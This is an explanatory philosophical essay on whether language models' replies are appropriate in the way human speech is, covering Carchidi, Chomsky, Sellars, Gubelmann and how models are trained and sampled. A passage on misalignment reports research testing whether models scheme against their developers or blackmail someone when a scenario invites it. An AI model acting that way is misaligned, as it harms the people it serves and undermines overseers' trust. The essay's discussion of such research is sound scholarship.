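# Are language models' outputs appropriate in the way human conduct is, or only as the outputs of a working device?

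## What it means for a reply to be appropriate, and how a language model produces one

An utterance or act is appropriate when it is fitting or correct in its situation. People often judge each other's speech this way, mostly without noticing. They now also describe as appropriate the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these programs on huge amounts of text to produce text. Philosophers disagree about whether "appropriate" means the same thing in both cases.

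Someone writes "My father died this morning" to a friend, who replies, "I'm so sorry, and you don't have to go through this alone." The person also sends this message to a chatbot and gets the same reply. That afternoon, the person finds the same sentence printed on a condolence card in the hospital shop.

The wording cannot separate the three cases, because it is identical. Five questions can:

- Does the reply suit the situation?
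- Is it correct by a norm?
- Did it come about because of the norm?
- Can anyone ask its producer to answer for it?
- Does anything matter to the producer?

Whether a reply suits the situation depends on the words and the occasion, and the friend's reply, the chatbot's reply and the card all suit it. But if the message had been "My father retired this morning", the friend and the chatbot would have produced different replies, while the card would still offer condolences. The card suits the situation only because a bereaved person happened to pick it up. If a cousin buys it and posts it, the cousin is responsible for the fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality sets out a view on which a sound is a word only because a speaker or a community of speakers has given it a meaning. On that view, the card's printed words also get their meaning from people.

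A norm is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone has written it down. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, divide norms into explicit ones, which people can state as rules, such as proverbs and laws, and implicit ones, which people cannot state in any agreed form even though they agree about the cases. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Condolence has an explicit norm that one should offer sympathy to the bereaved, and an implicit norm about how soon one may change the subject.

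A reply that suits the situation usually meets a norm too, but it can do one without the other. A brother who answers the news with one of their father's own terrible jokes may have sent exactly the right reply, even though he has broken the general norm. Leibo and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that norms govern what is appropriate among strangers, while what is appropriate among family and friends depends on the history of the particular people. The setting also matters, and they point out that what suits an assistant for writing comedy does not suit one that handles customer service.

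### Conforming to a norm and following one

The hardest of the five questions is whether the model produced the reply because of the norm. Conforming to a norm means doing what it requires, for whatever reason, while following a norm means doing so because the norm requires it. For example, a driver who stops at a red light only because the engine stalled conforms to the traffic rules without following them, whereas a driver who brakes for the light does both.

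Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, observes that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, since for every true condition there is a rule requiring that action under that condition. If it is raining when the friend replies, the friend has conformed to the rule "when it rains, console people", but nobody would say that this rule had anything to do with the reply. So the fact that a chatbot's reply matches the norms of condolence tells us very little about whether those norms played any part in producing it. It is hard to say what would have to be true for them to play a part, even for human beings. That question is the main subject of the literature on the rule-following problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

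The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a related distinction between two kinds of rule, and one of his examples is close to the case at hand. As Akagi (2009) explains in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, an agent satisfies a *rule of action*, such as the rule that you ought to keep a promise you have made, by doing what the rule specifies because of the rule. A *rule of criticism* specifies how something ought to be, without requiring it to act. Sellars's examples are that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock cannot act, and feeling sympathy is not an action, but a clock can still be right or wrong and a person can still fail to feel the sympathy they ought to, whereas falling chalk cannot get anything wrong.

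Akagi traces the clock's kind of correctness to its designer, maker and keeper, whose combined efforts select for the precise timing of the chime. People apply this standard from outside, so it can change while the clock stays the same. A clock stopped at ten past four is a bad clock on a kitchen wall, but it is right for a play whose only scene takes place at that time. Thermometers are similar. Sellars granted that they can be highly reliable but denied that they know anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* puts his view, a knower must also be responsive to reasons and sensitive to standards of correctness and appropriateness.

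Some standards don't depend on a user, however. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss a frog with a neural state that is triggered by flies and sometimes by a passing bee. Philosophers want to call the response to the bee an error, and they usually justify this by appealing to the state's function, which a history of selection can determine. Evolution is one such history, and on their account a learning process can be another, though for some artificial systems the designers' intentions might determine the function instead. The frog's response to the bee is an error whether or not anyone judges it to be one. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether training one is more like making a clock or more like the evolution of a frog.

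It remains to ask whether the producer of a reply takes on a commitment by making it, and whether the producer is entitled to make it. A friend who writes "you don't have to go through this alone" takes on a *commitment*, something to be answerable for. If the friend then doesn't call for a month, the bereaved person can reproach the friend, but nobody can reproach the card. Some remarks also require an *entitlement*, the standing to make them. For example, a doctor may tell the family that the father felt no pain, but a stranger on the bus may not. If someone asks a chatbot "Did you mean that?", it will produce more text, but it is hard to say whether the new text amounts to answering for the old. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents this as a dilemma: either chatbots do not speak, and people are badly mistaken about their output, or people need to widen the notion of responsibility.

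Whether anything matters to the producer is another question. An undertaker on his fourth funeral of the week may follow every norm of condolence and answer for each word while this particular death means nothing to him, though other things, such as his reputation, do matter to him. When a dog whines because its owner is crying, something seems to matter to the dog, but it follows no norm of condolence. So evidence on one of these questions is not automatically evidence on another, and many arguments about chatbots go wrong by assuming that it is.

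### How a language model produces a reply

We are familiar with how the friend arrives at the sentence, at least from doing the same ourselves, but the model's process needs explaining. Millière and Buckner's account covers most of it.

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large piece of arithmetic. It receives text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Successive layers of calculation update each token's numbers based on the other tokens, which is how the network can link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The network then outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, adjustable numbers that start out useless and that training gradually improves.

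Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, engineers run the network over text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result, a base model, is very good at continuing text but not much good at conversation. Given "My father died this morning", it might continue "and I still had to open the shop", because a short story could run that way. That is a perfectly good continuation, but it would be a dreadful reply to a grieving person.

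*Post-training* adapts the base model to produce replies. Engineers train it further on selected examples of prompts with good responses, which give it the format and norms of conversation. People or automatic graders then rank alternative replies, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of output that ranked higher. The usual targets are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The resulting behaviour closely fits what Sellars called *pattern-governed behaviour*, which shows a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it, not because anyone producing it intends the pattern.

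When a user types the sentence about the father, the model takes in the whole conversation so far as one sequence and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Suppose the reply already reads "I'm so". The example below uses invented numbers and only three possible next words.

| Next word | After "My father died this morning" | After "My father came home from hospital this morning" |
|---|---|---|
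| sorry | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| sad | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| glad | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The program now *samples*: it draws one word at random, with these probabilities as the odds. It adds the word to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, gets a fresh set of probabilities and draws again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product,

P(reply | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × … ,

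with each factor depending on everything before it. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which lifts "sorry" in the first column from 0.90 to about 0.99.

Appropriateness belongs to the whole reply in its situation, so no single word the model draws is appropriate or inappropriate by itself. At the original setting, about three runs in a hundred will begin "I'm so glad", which looks badly wrong on its own. But the probabilities for the next word depend on "glad", and the reply may well come out as "I'm so glad you told me", which is kind.

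Many recent models also write out working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they reply. A trace for the condolence might contain the words "The user is bereaved, so the reply should be short and warm." A norm stated in the trace may have guided the reply, but its presence there doesn't establish that it did. Millière and Buckner review evidence that the content and logical validity of a trace can be surprisingly unconnected with whether the final answer is correct, and that some models have done better after training on traces that were invalid or nonsensical.

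An *agent* is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop with tools to take many steps towards a goal. The model outputs a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer text. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as gathering context, taking action and then verifying the results. Someone who tells an agent to "deal with my messages today" may send a condolence, and perhaps flowers, over a death they have not yet heard about, and it is not obvious whether they or the agent consoled the bereaved.

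The program does not look up the norms of condolence and decide to honour them at any step in this procedure. Millière and Buckner call it a *redescription fallacy* to conclude that a model cannot be following anything because it only predicts tokens. They argue that this kind of inference leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. They are right that the inference fails. Its failure does not show that models do follow norms, only that the training objective is not enough to settle the question.

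### The question, and five answers to it

A person's reply can meet the norms of a situation because it was the right thing to say. Can the same ever be true of a language model's reply, or is it "appropriate" only in the sense that engineers shaped the model's outputs to fit human standards and people judge that they fit?

Vincent Carchidi's *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026) argues that language models' outputs are appropriate only as the outputs of a working device. It calls this *functional appropriateness*: the outputs are regular enough for people to interpret them as meaningful, and they function or malfunction relative to human purposes. Philosophers who draw on Immanuel Kant hold that a speaker needs purposes of its own, which an engineered mechanism lacks. Followers of Sellars hold that a speaker must be bound by the rules of a language rather than merely conform to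 them, and must be able to justify what it says and be open to challenge over it. Others reply that models already take part in norm-governed language. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) argues that both sides of this debate conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. Leibo and colleagues model people, too, as completing patterns, within communities whose approval and disapproval determine what counts as appropriate.

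## The view that model outputs are appropriate only as the outputs of a working device

Carchidi's position on language models starts from a test that the French philosopher René Descartes proposed in 1637. Many thinkers of his time held the mechanical philosophy, the view that nature is one elaborate machine and that its parts and the ways they push on each other explain everything it does. Descartes saw that this raised the problem of how anyone could find out that a machine built to look and move like a human being had no mind.

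Descartes proposed testing a machine by talking to it. He granted that a machine could utter words, even the right words when something acted on its body, as a doll might say "ouch" when squeezed. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply appropriately to whatever people said in its presence. The standard is low, since Descartes points out that even the least intelligent people meet it.

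Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, made the test more exact in 1668. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, quotes Cordemoy's conditions for accepting that another body has a mind like his own. The body's signs must have no fixed connection with its own state or surroundings, and they must agree with the signs he makes. They must also give him new ideas that bear on what he was already thinking about. Suppose someone writes "My father died this morning" and a friend answers, "Did he ever finish the boat?" The message doesn't mention a boat, but the bereaved person sees at once why the friend asked.

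The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar-looking test in 1950. In his Imitation Game, an interrogator talks with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator takes it for the human. Turing meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Descartes, however, was trying to detect something real, and the American linguist Noam Chomsky compares Descartes's test to using litmus paper to detect acid. The difference matters to Carchidi because a machine can pass Turing's test just by seeming human to a judge, whatever its relation to its surroundings.

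### The creative aspect of language use

Chomsky revived the older observations in the twentieth century, but he dropped the immaterial soul and treated the observations as describing a freedom that human beings have as a species. He called this freedom the *creative aspect of language use*, and "creative" covers a remark about the weather as much as a poem. Its three parts are stimulus-freedom, unboundedness and appropriateness.

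*Stimulus-freedom* is the claim that circumstances prompt what people say without causing it. Chomsky's best-known argument for it comes from his 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech as responses controlled by stimuli. If somebody looks at a red chair and says "red", Skinner would attribute the word to the chair's redness, and if they say "chair", he would attribute it to some other property of the chair. Chomsky objected that we can identify the controlling stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory cannot predict what anyone will say. This objection shows that Skinner's theory is empty, but speech could still have causes, and philosophers such as Georges Rey hold that circumstances compel speech as much as they compel a machine's motions.

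*Unboundedness* is the ability to form an unlimited number of sentences from a finite set of parts. People use many stock phrases in everyday talk, but they aren't limited to them. Carchidi contrasts this ability with animal communication, since no other species appears to combine signals into new meanings without limit.

*Appropriateness* is the hardest of the three to define. If circumstances do not cause speech, being caused by them cannot be what makes a remark appropriate. Chomsky wrote instead of an "obscure relation of appropriateness" between what people say and the situation they say it in. He came closest to defining it when he described how listeners recognise it. They might have reacted in a similar way themselves, and the remark evokes thoughts in them that correspond to the speaker's. Carchidi, following the philosopher James McGilvray, infers that serving a specified goal can't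 be what makes a remark appropriate either. The question about the boat may comfort the bereaved person, but it would still be appropriate if it made them cry.

Speech is creative in this sense only when it is unbounded, free from control by stimuli and appropriate to the situation. A program that assembles grammatical sentences at random is unbounded, and no stimulus controls what it prints, but its sentences don't suit the situation. A program that announces the moves in a chess game might produce a new and fitting sentence every time, but the position on the board determines the sentence. A butler who knows only ten phrases may choose freely and well among them, but he can't say anything new when none of them fits. Ordinary speech has all three features. This is puzzling because scientists usually explain behaviour as determined, random or a mixture of the two, and speech that is both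 free and appropriate doesn't seem to be any of these.

Chomsky and his colleagues responded by dividing the problem. Turing and other mathematicians had shown in the 1930s how a finite device can generate infinitely many outputs, so linguists could study the capacity to form sentences as a kind of computation. They left aside the question of why a person says one thing rather than another on a given occasion, which Chomsky thinks may always remain a mystery. Carchidi calls the first part *productivity*, the power to build new structures out of given elements according to a system of rules, and the second *creativity*, the free and appropriate use of that power. He thinks people have mistaken the rising productivity of language models for creativity.

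### Carchidi's argument about language models

The title of *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* comes from Chomsky's summary of the Cartesian view. On this view, circumstances can incite a person to speak and incline them towards certain words without impelling them, whereas a machine can only be impelled. Carchidi argues in four steps that language models are only impelled, as machines are.

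He first argues that a model always produces an output when it receives an input, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise, and produces nothing when it receives no input. A person, by contrast, can ignore a question or start talking about the sea after a long silence.

Next, he argues that the input fixes the output. The prompt starts the model's internal calculations, those calculations produce the reply, and the process stays tied throughout to the context the prompt established. Skinner's difficulty does not arise, because an observer can identify the prompt as the stimulus before the model produces a word, without knowing the user's mood or even what the message is about. So Carchidi thinks that causes explain a model's outputs but not human remarks.

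Carchidi's third step is to argue that models' outputs suit their situations better with each generation because engineers kept reshaping them to agree with what people, and especially experts, judge to be right. On this account, the relation between a model and its prompt stayed the same throughout. This answers the objection that the improvement might suggest models have acquired the human ability. OpenAI has reported such improvement since 2019, when it described GPT-2 as still far from usable in practice and, on some tasks, no better than chance. It reported strong improvements in GPT-3 in 2020. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, and that GPT-4 made things up less often.

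Carchidi concludes that a model can only function or malfunction, so he calls the appropriateness of its outputs functional. The standards come from the people, who use the model for their own purposes and treat it as "an extension of ourselves", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Richard McDonough. He notes that Reto Gubelmann separates malfunctioning from acting on intentions in a similar way, by asking whether a model's outputs trace back to what its creator specified.

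The history of the GPT models is weak evidence for this conclusion. A law student can also move from the bottom tenth to the top tenth by bringing her answers closer to what examiners consider right, and we wouldn't conclude that her answers are appropriate only as the outputs of a working device. We assume she has come to see why they are right, though her marks alone wouldn't show it. A model's marks likewise don't show that it has failed to see this. The argument therefore depends mostly on Carchidi's claims about inputs.

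Carchidi applies his view to a difficult case from mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Carchidi accepts that the disproof is new and correct, but holds that the output was appropriate only in that it did what people wanted. The model probably ran several times, each run stood in the same relation to its input, and one yielded a correct result. He adds that this would be so even if the model's internal structures allowed it to know or understand that the disproof was accurate.

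With that addition, no evidence that models understand mathematics could refute the claim, but the claim is also much narrower than it sounds. Someone who hears that a model's outputs are "only functionally appropriate" will probably conclude that the model doesn't understand them, and Carchidi's argument gives no reason for that conclusion.

Mathematics also has a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Whether mathematicians wanted the disproof or were pleased with it has no bearing on its validity. Carchidi can answer that validity belongs to the content of the text, while he is talking about the model's relation to its surroundings. That is a fair answer, but in giving it he would concede that an output can be correct by a norm unrelated to its usefulness.

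Carchidi uses the same reasoning against talk of *misalignment*, the usual term for AI systems acting against the aims or values of the people they are supposed to serve. Researchers have tested whether models will scheme against their developers or blackmail someone when a scenario gives them the chance. He objects that a model in such a test cannot choose otherwise, so its output is a function of the researchers' scenario, and "blackmail" describes only the content of the text. He thinks the researchers have found a malfunction and given it a name that suggests intentions.

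But a blackmail letter is hard to call a malfunction under Carchidi's own definition. He holds that a malfunctioning model lacks the regularity that lets people interpret its outputs as meaningful, and a blackmail letter must be meaningful to work as a threat. He could say instead that the model malfunctions by failing to serve human purposes. A garbled reply and a well-planned threat would then count as the same kind of failure, although engineers would have to prevent them in different ways. Even engineers who avoid talking about intentions need a term for a system that works competently towards the wrong end.

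### Three senses of "functional"

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the word "functional" and its relatives, which can mean at least three things. A device may be functional because it serves somebody's goal. Its output may be a mathematical function of its input, so that the same input always gives the same output. Or the device may be functional because it works as designed. A good kitchen thermometer is functional in all three ways, but another device may be functional in only one or two.

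| | Does it serve someone's goal? | Does its input settle its output? | Does it work as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that draws lottery numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high | Yes, for a cook who subtracts five | Yes | No |
| A stone falling off a cliff | No | Yes, the height settles its speed on landing | Nobody designed it |

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* relies on all three senses. Carchidi uses the mathematical sense when he describes a model's output as a function of its input. When he says that a model functions or malfunctions, he means that it works or doesn't, judged by the ends that people give it. In one sentence he moves between senses, saying that the actions of agents are functions of their local environment and that an agent improves by executing "these functions" more appropriately by a human standard. But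 a mathematical dependence, such as that of a falling stone's speed on the height of the cliff, isn't a job that can be done well or badly.

The slide matters because Carchidi denies in his 2024 paper that human appropriateness is functional in the sense of serving a specified goal. To show that models differ in this respect, he needs to show that the appropriateness of their outputs does consist in serving such a goal. He would not establish this by showing that the outputs depend on inputs, as the stone's speed depends on the cliff.

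An extra premise could connect the two claims. If the input determines the output, the model may contribute nothing that could make the output right or wrong, so the standard has to come from the people who use it. Carchidi may have this premise in mind, but many philosophers say a frog makes an error when it takes a passing bee for a fly, even though its response is about as stimulus-bound as behaviour gets. If they are right, behaviour that a stimulus determines can still be subject to a standard that no user supplied. Carchidi would then have to show that training gives a model no such standard, and his observations about inputs don't show this.

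### Whether needing an input means that the input settles the output

The claim that the input settles the output is itself doubtful. A witness in court may say nothing until a lawyer asks a question, but the question doesn't settle the testimony. In the same way, a model may need a prompt before it produces anything, while other things help to determine what it produces:

output = F(prompt, weights, random draws).

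The prompt alone doesn't determine a model's reply, because models with different weights can give different replies to the same prompt. Even with the same weights, the prompt determines only the probabilities of the next word, not which word is drawn. Carchidi writes that a model generates its output deterministically, but grants in the same paper that the content is to some degree indeterminate. Both statements can be true if the first is about calculating the probabilities and the second is about drawing the word.

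Some simple arithmetic shows how much the draw can leave open. With the invented odds from the previous section for the word after "I'm so", the chance that two separate runs draw the same word is

0.90² + 0.07² + 0.03² ≈ 0.816.

If every word in a forty-word reply were as uncertain as that one, the chance that two runs gave the same reply would be 0.816⁴⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. A bereaved person who sent the same message twice would almost certainly get two different replies, and both would most likely be suitable.

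Carchidi anticipates an appeal to randomness and argues that acting at random does not make a machine creative. Its behaviour would also have to be independent of identifiable stimuli, intentional, and appropriate in the judgement of people who do not regard the machine as an extension of themselves. He is right that chance is not freedom, since a lottery machine has no free will. But even if sampling gives models no freedom, it is a problem for his argument, because it means that the prompt alone does not determine which words a model produces.

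Replies remain suitable even though sampling varies their words, because training has adjusted the weights so that most of the probable words are fitting. Neither chance nor the prompt alone can explain this. If model outputs are appropriate only in some lesser sense, the reason is more likely to be how training produced those weights than the fact that someone typed a message. Carchidi's remarks about engineers selecting the outputs that people approve of are therefore more relevant than his remarks about stimuli.

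His conditions are also hard to test. Whether a judge treats a machine as an extension of herself depends on the judge, and two judges could have different attitudes when reading the same reply from the same machine. It isn't clear what a model would have to do, or what anyone would have to observe, for a reply to count as appropriate in the way human conduct is.

People need prompting too. The friend would not have asked about the boat that morning if the message had not arrived. In his 2024 paper, Carchidi accepts that local stimuli elicit human speech and denies only that they cause it, so a difference between people and models would have to lie in causation. He has a point here, because researchers can rerun a model with the same weights and the same random draws, change one word of the prompt, and see what difference that word made. Nobody can rerun a human conversation this way. But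 this could be a difference in what experimenters can do rather than in how free the speaker is.

A model sits idle until something prompts it, though an engineer can easily have a clock send it a short message every half hour. Carchidi thinks that the need to program this only reinforces his point. But people who are awake are always receiving input too, so no one knows what a person would say without any.

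#### Agents and Moltbook

The claim is harder to defend for agents, because they can keep acting long after anyone has instructed them. Carchidi discusses eighteen design patterns for agents, catalogued by Yue Liu and colleagues. Some of these agents criticise and revise their own plans, some vote with other agents on what to do, and some collect data from their surroundings to anticipate what a user will want. Carchidi observes that in every pattern the agent serves an identifiable human goal. He accepts that a human instruction isn't always the only stimulus, but holds that every action is still linked to some input, even if that input came long before.

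To maintain this, Carchidi has to define "input" very broadly. After an agent has run for a few hours, much of its model's input may be the model's own earlier output and the results of commands it issued. Suppose an agent reads four hundred of its user's emails and then books a dentist. An observer can identify an email about toothache as the stimulus only after seeing the booking, which is very close to Chomsky's complaint about Skinner. Carchidi has a partial answer, since a log can record everything the agent received, and researchers can delete the email and run the agent again. But he originally claimed that an observer can identify the stimulus in advance and without knowing the details of the situation. For a long-running agent, that is true only if "the stimulus" means everything the agent has received so far.

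He also considers the suggestion that agents might show creativity if people released them into an open-ended environment. The nearest existing case is Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had made more than 120,000 posts there, including some about forming unions and about a religion called Crustafarianism. Carchidi points out that a person has to register each agent and direct it to post on specific subjects, and that a "heartbeat" function then prompts it at intervals to take part. He concludes that the posts are appropriate only in that they successfully simulate human social media.

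These facts undermine the more excited reports about Moltbook, because a reader can't tell from a post how much of it came from the owner's directions. For the same reason, the site is poor evidence that agents without directions wouldn't have posted similar things. To find out, someone would have to run agents without assigning them subjects and look at what they posted. The heartbeat would still be an input, but it contains nothing about unions or religion, so it could hardly determine what an agent posts about them.

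### Models as a scientific account of creative language use

Carchidi says only that nobody knows whether science will ever explain ordinary human speech. Chandra Sripada, Andrew McInnerney and Richard Lewis are much more hopeful. In July 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), which argues that language models can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. Sripada and colleagues go further and call language models the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use. They argue against Chomsky's remark that we are as far as Descartes was from understanding what enables people to speak in a way that is innovative, free from stimulus control and appropriate.

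Their evidence is partly about behaviour. They cite studies which found that models produce humanlike levels of novelty and adapt their style to the person they are conversing with, and that people in a Turing test could not reliably tell a model from a human being. But they are mainly interested in how models do this, and they propose four mechanisms:

- **A vast number of features.** A feature here is a pattern of activity in the network that stands for some property of the text. Even fairly small models have millions of them, which allows very fine distinctions between contexts, such as between a father who has died and one who has retired.
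- **Attention.** This part of the network picks out the details of a conversation that matter at each point, so that "died" affects what follows "I'm so".
- **Generation one token at a time.** It breaks the unmanageable problem of choosing a whole reply into many small ones, and the result can be a sentence that no one has written before.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The feedback stage of post-training fits replies to the goals of the situation.

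Sripada and colleagues believe that the ability appears only at a very large scale. They think earlier dialogue programs were bound to lack it because engineers built them by hand for narrow subjects and gave them far too few distinctions to work with.

Generating text token by token helps to explain unboundedness, and the other three mechanisms help to explain appropriateness. Whether any of them explains stimulus-freedom depends on what the term means, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Sripada and colleagues take it to mean that speech goes beyond fixed associations between stimulus and response. Models seem to meet that description, since the same phrase can get quite different replies in different conversations. Carchidi takes Chomsky to mean that speech is uncaused. On that reading, no mechanism could explain it, because describing a mechanism means describing causes.

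A more substantial disagreement is about how people connect intelligently with their situation, that is, how they find the few fitting sentences among the endless possible ones. Carchidi argues that pointing to complicated internal states leaves this out, but the mechanisms in the commentary are proposals about how it happens. He can say that models only imitate the result, though he can no longer say that nobody has any idea how a mechanism could select fitting sentences in open-ended conversation.

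It doesn't follow that people select them in the same way. Philip Resnik, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, warns against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared ability. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also imagines two aliens who come to Earth, read nearly everything ever written and become wonderful conversationalists, and he asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. His objection counts against using models to explain *human* creativity, but not against the weaker conclusion that some mechanism can produce speech that is both varied and appropriate, which Descartes thought impossible.

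Sripada and colleagues concede that models have more difficulty than people with irony, indirect requests and implied meanings, although the study they cite dates from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since. They also concede that the most impressive models learn from internet-scale text, far more language than any child hears. They regard these differences as topics for research, not as reasons to give up the approach.

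Carchidi grants that models are productive, but Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman, commenting on the same article, point out a further difference, which is that children can create linguistic structure that nobody around them uses. Deaf children who have no access to a sign language invent gesture systems with more structure than their hearing families' gestures. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, each new group of pupils added grammar to the signs of the group before, and within a few groups the signs had become a language. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture wrote its disproof in a language and notation that people had already made, so the disproof doesn't demonstrate this ability. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman note that simple neural networks have developed rudimentary codes in cooperative games, but they think it uncertain whether language models could ever create a system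 as rich as the one a single deaf child can invent.

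## The view that a speaker needs purposes of its own

Carchidi's argument depends on how a model's outputs relate to its inputs. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from the idea that speaking is a way of acting. People speak to convince, console, threaten or show off, and a priest can baptise a child partly by saying the right words. J. L. Austin and John Searle developed this idea in the mid-twentieth century and called these actions *speech acts*. Searle held that the speech act, rather than the word or sentence, is the basic unit of communication.

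Gubelmann adds that nobody acts without intending something, a premise most philosophers of action accept. If a gust of wind lifts a man's arm, he hasn't raised it. Speakers must therefore have intentions, and since Gubelmann thinks language models have none, he concludes that they are not speakers.

He means intention in the everyday sense. Suppose Yacob offends his mother-in-law. If he meant to, he insulted her and is responsible for the insult. If he didn't, he may have been thoughtless. She may feel the same either way until he explains himself.

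Gubelmann compares a model's advice to the trail of a tortoise that, by coincidence, scratches the solution to a passing walker's deepest problem into the sand. The tortoise hasn't told the walker anything. Gubelmann grants that ChatGPT is far more likely than a tortoise to give good advice, but he denies that this makes it a speaker. However, the tortoise would have left the same trail whoever was walking by, while a model's advice changes with what the user types, so it isn't a coincidence when the advice fits the user's problem. Gubelmann therefore needs a reason to think that whatever explains the fit isn't an intention, and he takes one from Immanuel Kant.

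### A watch and a living cell

Kant contrasted mechanisms with organisms. Gubelmann's example of a mechanism is a Swiss watch built to show the time, the date and the moon's phase for centuries. Each wheel pushes the next, so someone who understood the watch could calculate its state on 28 December 2199. The time it shows can count as wrong only because its maker decided what the watch was for.

An organism builds and maintains itself. A single cell turns lifeless matter into more cell, maintains its membrane, and repairs damage. When it stops doing these things, it is dead. What the cell does therefore succeeds or fails by whether it helps the cell survive, a standard that nobody imposed on it. Gubelmann is reluctant to say that a cell intends anything, but he thinks intention grows out of this kind of striving. A crow that drops a nut on the road does intend to crack it, but if drivers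 stop to photograph the crow, it has caused a traffic jam without intending to.

Gubelmann admits that language models aren't quite like watches, because nobody wrote the rules they use. In the original 2017 network design behind today's models, one part appeared to have learned to link pronouns to the nouns they stand for, although no engineer had assigned it that job. So Gubelmann grants models *cognitive autonomy*, the ability to find their own means to a goal. He denies that they set goals, and points out that they do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

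He even suggests that models could be small first steps towards non-biological organisms that might one day speak. He thinks that by then they would no longer be artificial in Kant's sense, so "artificial speaker" may be a contradiction in terms.

### The malfunction test

Gubelmann also proposes a test, by which a system can act only if it makes sense to distinguish its malfunctioning from its doing wrong on purpose. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and receives advice so bad that they will never get near one. The program may have malfunctioned, or it may have been working properly and given bad advice to protect the deer. If the second explanation makes no sense for ChatGPT, then ChatGPT doesn't act. Gubelmann adds that protecting the deer would have to be the program's own goal, not the effect of a safety rule imposed by its makers.

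Gubelmann's other example is a racist in San Francisco who tells her AI assistant to order a dish from a Chinese restaurant. Her order is ungrammatical and full of slurs, and the staff speak only Chinese. The assistant corrects the grammar, replaces the slurs with neutral words, translates the order and makes the call, and she gets her dinner. The assistant does nearly all the work of communicating, but Gubelmann says it intends none of it, since it isn't hungry and has no wish to spare the staff her insults. He thinks it would be comical to suspect it of mistranslating on purpose so that she would get a dish she didn't want.

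Gubelmann applies the same reasoning to an imaginary police robot that decides whether to fine speeding drivers. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who devised the example, think that the robot performs a speech act when it announces its verdict. Gubelmann replies that a human officer can write down the wrong plate number by mistake or on purpose, whereas the robot can get it wrong only by mistake.

The test requires that the system can do wrong on purpose and that the purpose is its own. A speaker can meet the first requirement without the second. A soldier who lies to a prisoner under orders lies on purpose, although an officer chose the goal. Gubelmann mentions soldiers who commit crimes under orders, and notes that courts tend to treat them more leniently because they were less free. But even a lenient court treats the soldier as having done something, and it would never treat her rifle that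 way. So it seems possible to act, and to speak, for a goal that somebody else set.

### Norms that come from having something to lose

Other philosophers have developed the contrast between mechanisms and organisms without relying on Kant. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) draw on *enactivism*, the view that minds arise from the way living bodies cope with their surroundings. A rival view treats thinking as drawing inferences from information. Someone who reads that it will rain infers that they should take an umbrella, and a model can make the same inference. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that models may well count as able to act by this standard, but they think the standard is too low, because an action has to come from the system itself and serve its own goals or norms.

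Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It continually produces the parts it is made of, and so keeps itself distinct from the water around it. Because it has to do this to survive, sugar is good for it, since it feeds on it, and poison is bad for it, since it destroys its membrane. It also swims under its own power rather than drifting in a current. So it is an individual, it has norms of its own, and it is the source of what it does.

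Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two of these conditions. It does not produce itself, and its conversations don't change its weights. Engineers chose the measure of error used to train it, and nothing happens to it if it answers badly. They think it partly meets the remaining condition when it runs as an agent, because its own plans and notes then help determine what it does next. They call a model's output *purpose-structured*, meaning that it has the form of purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote the training text. For example, a chatbot's condolence reads like an attempt to comfort because many people wrote similar sentences when they were trying to comfort someone.

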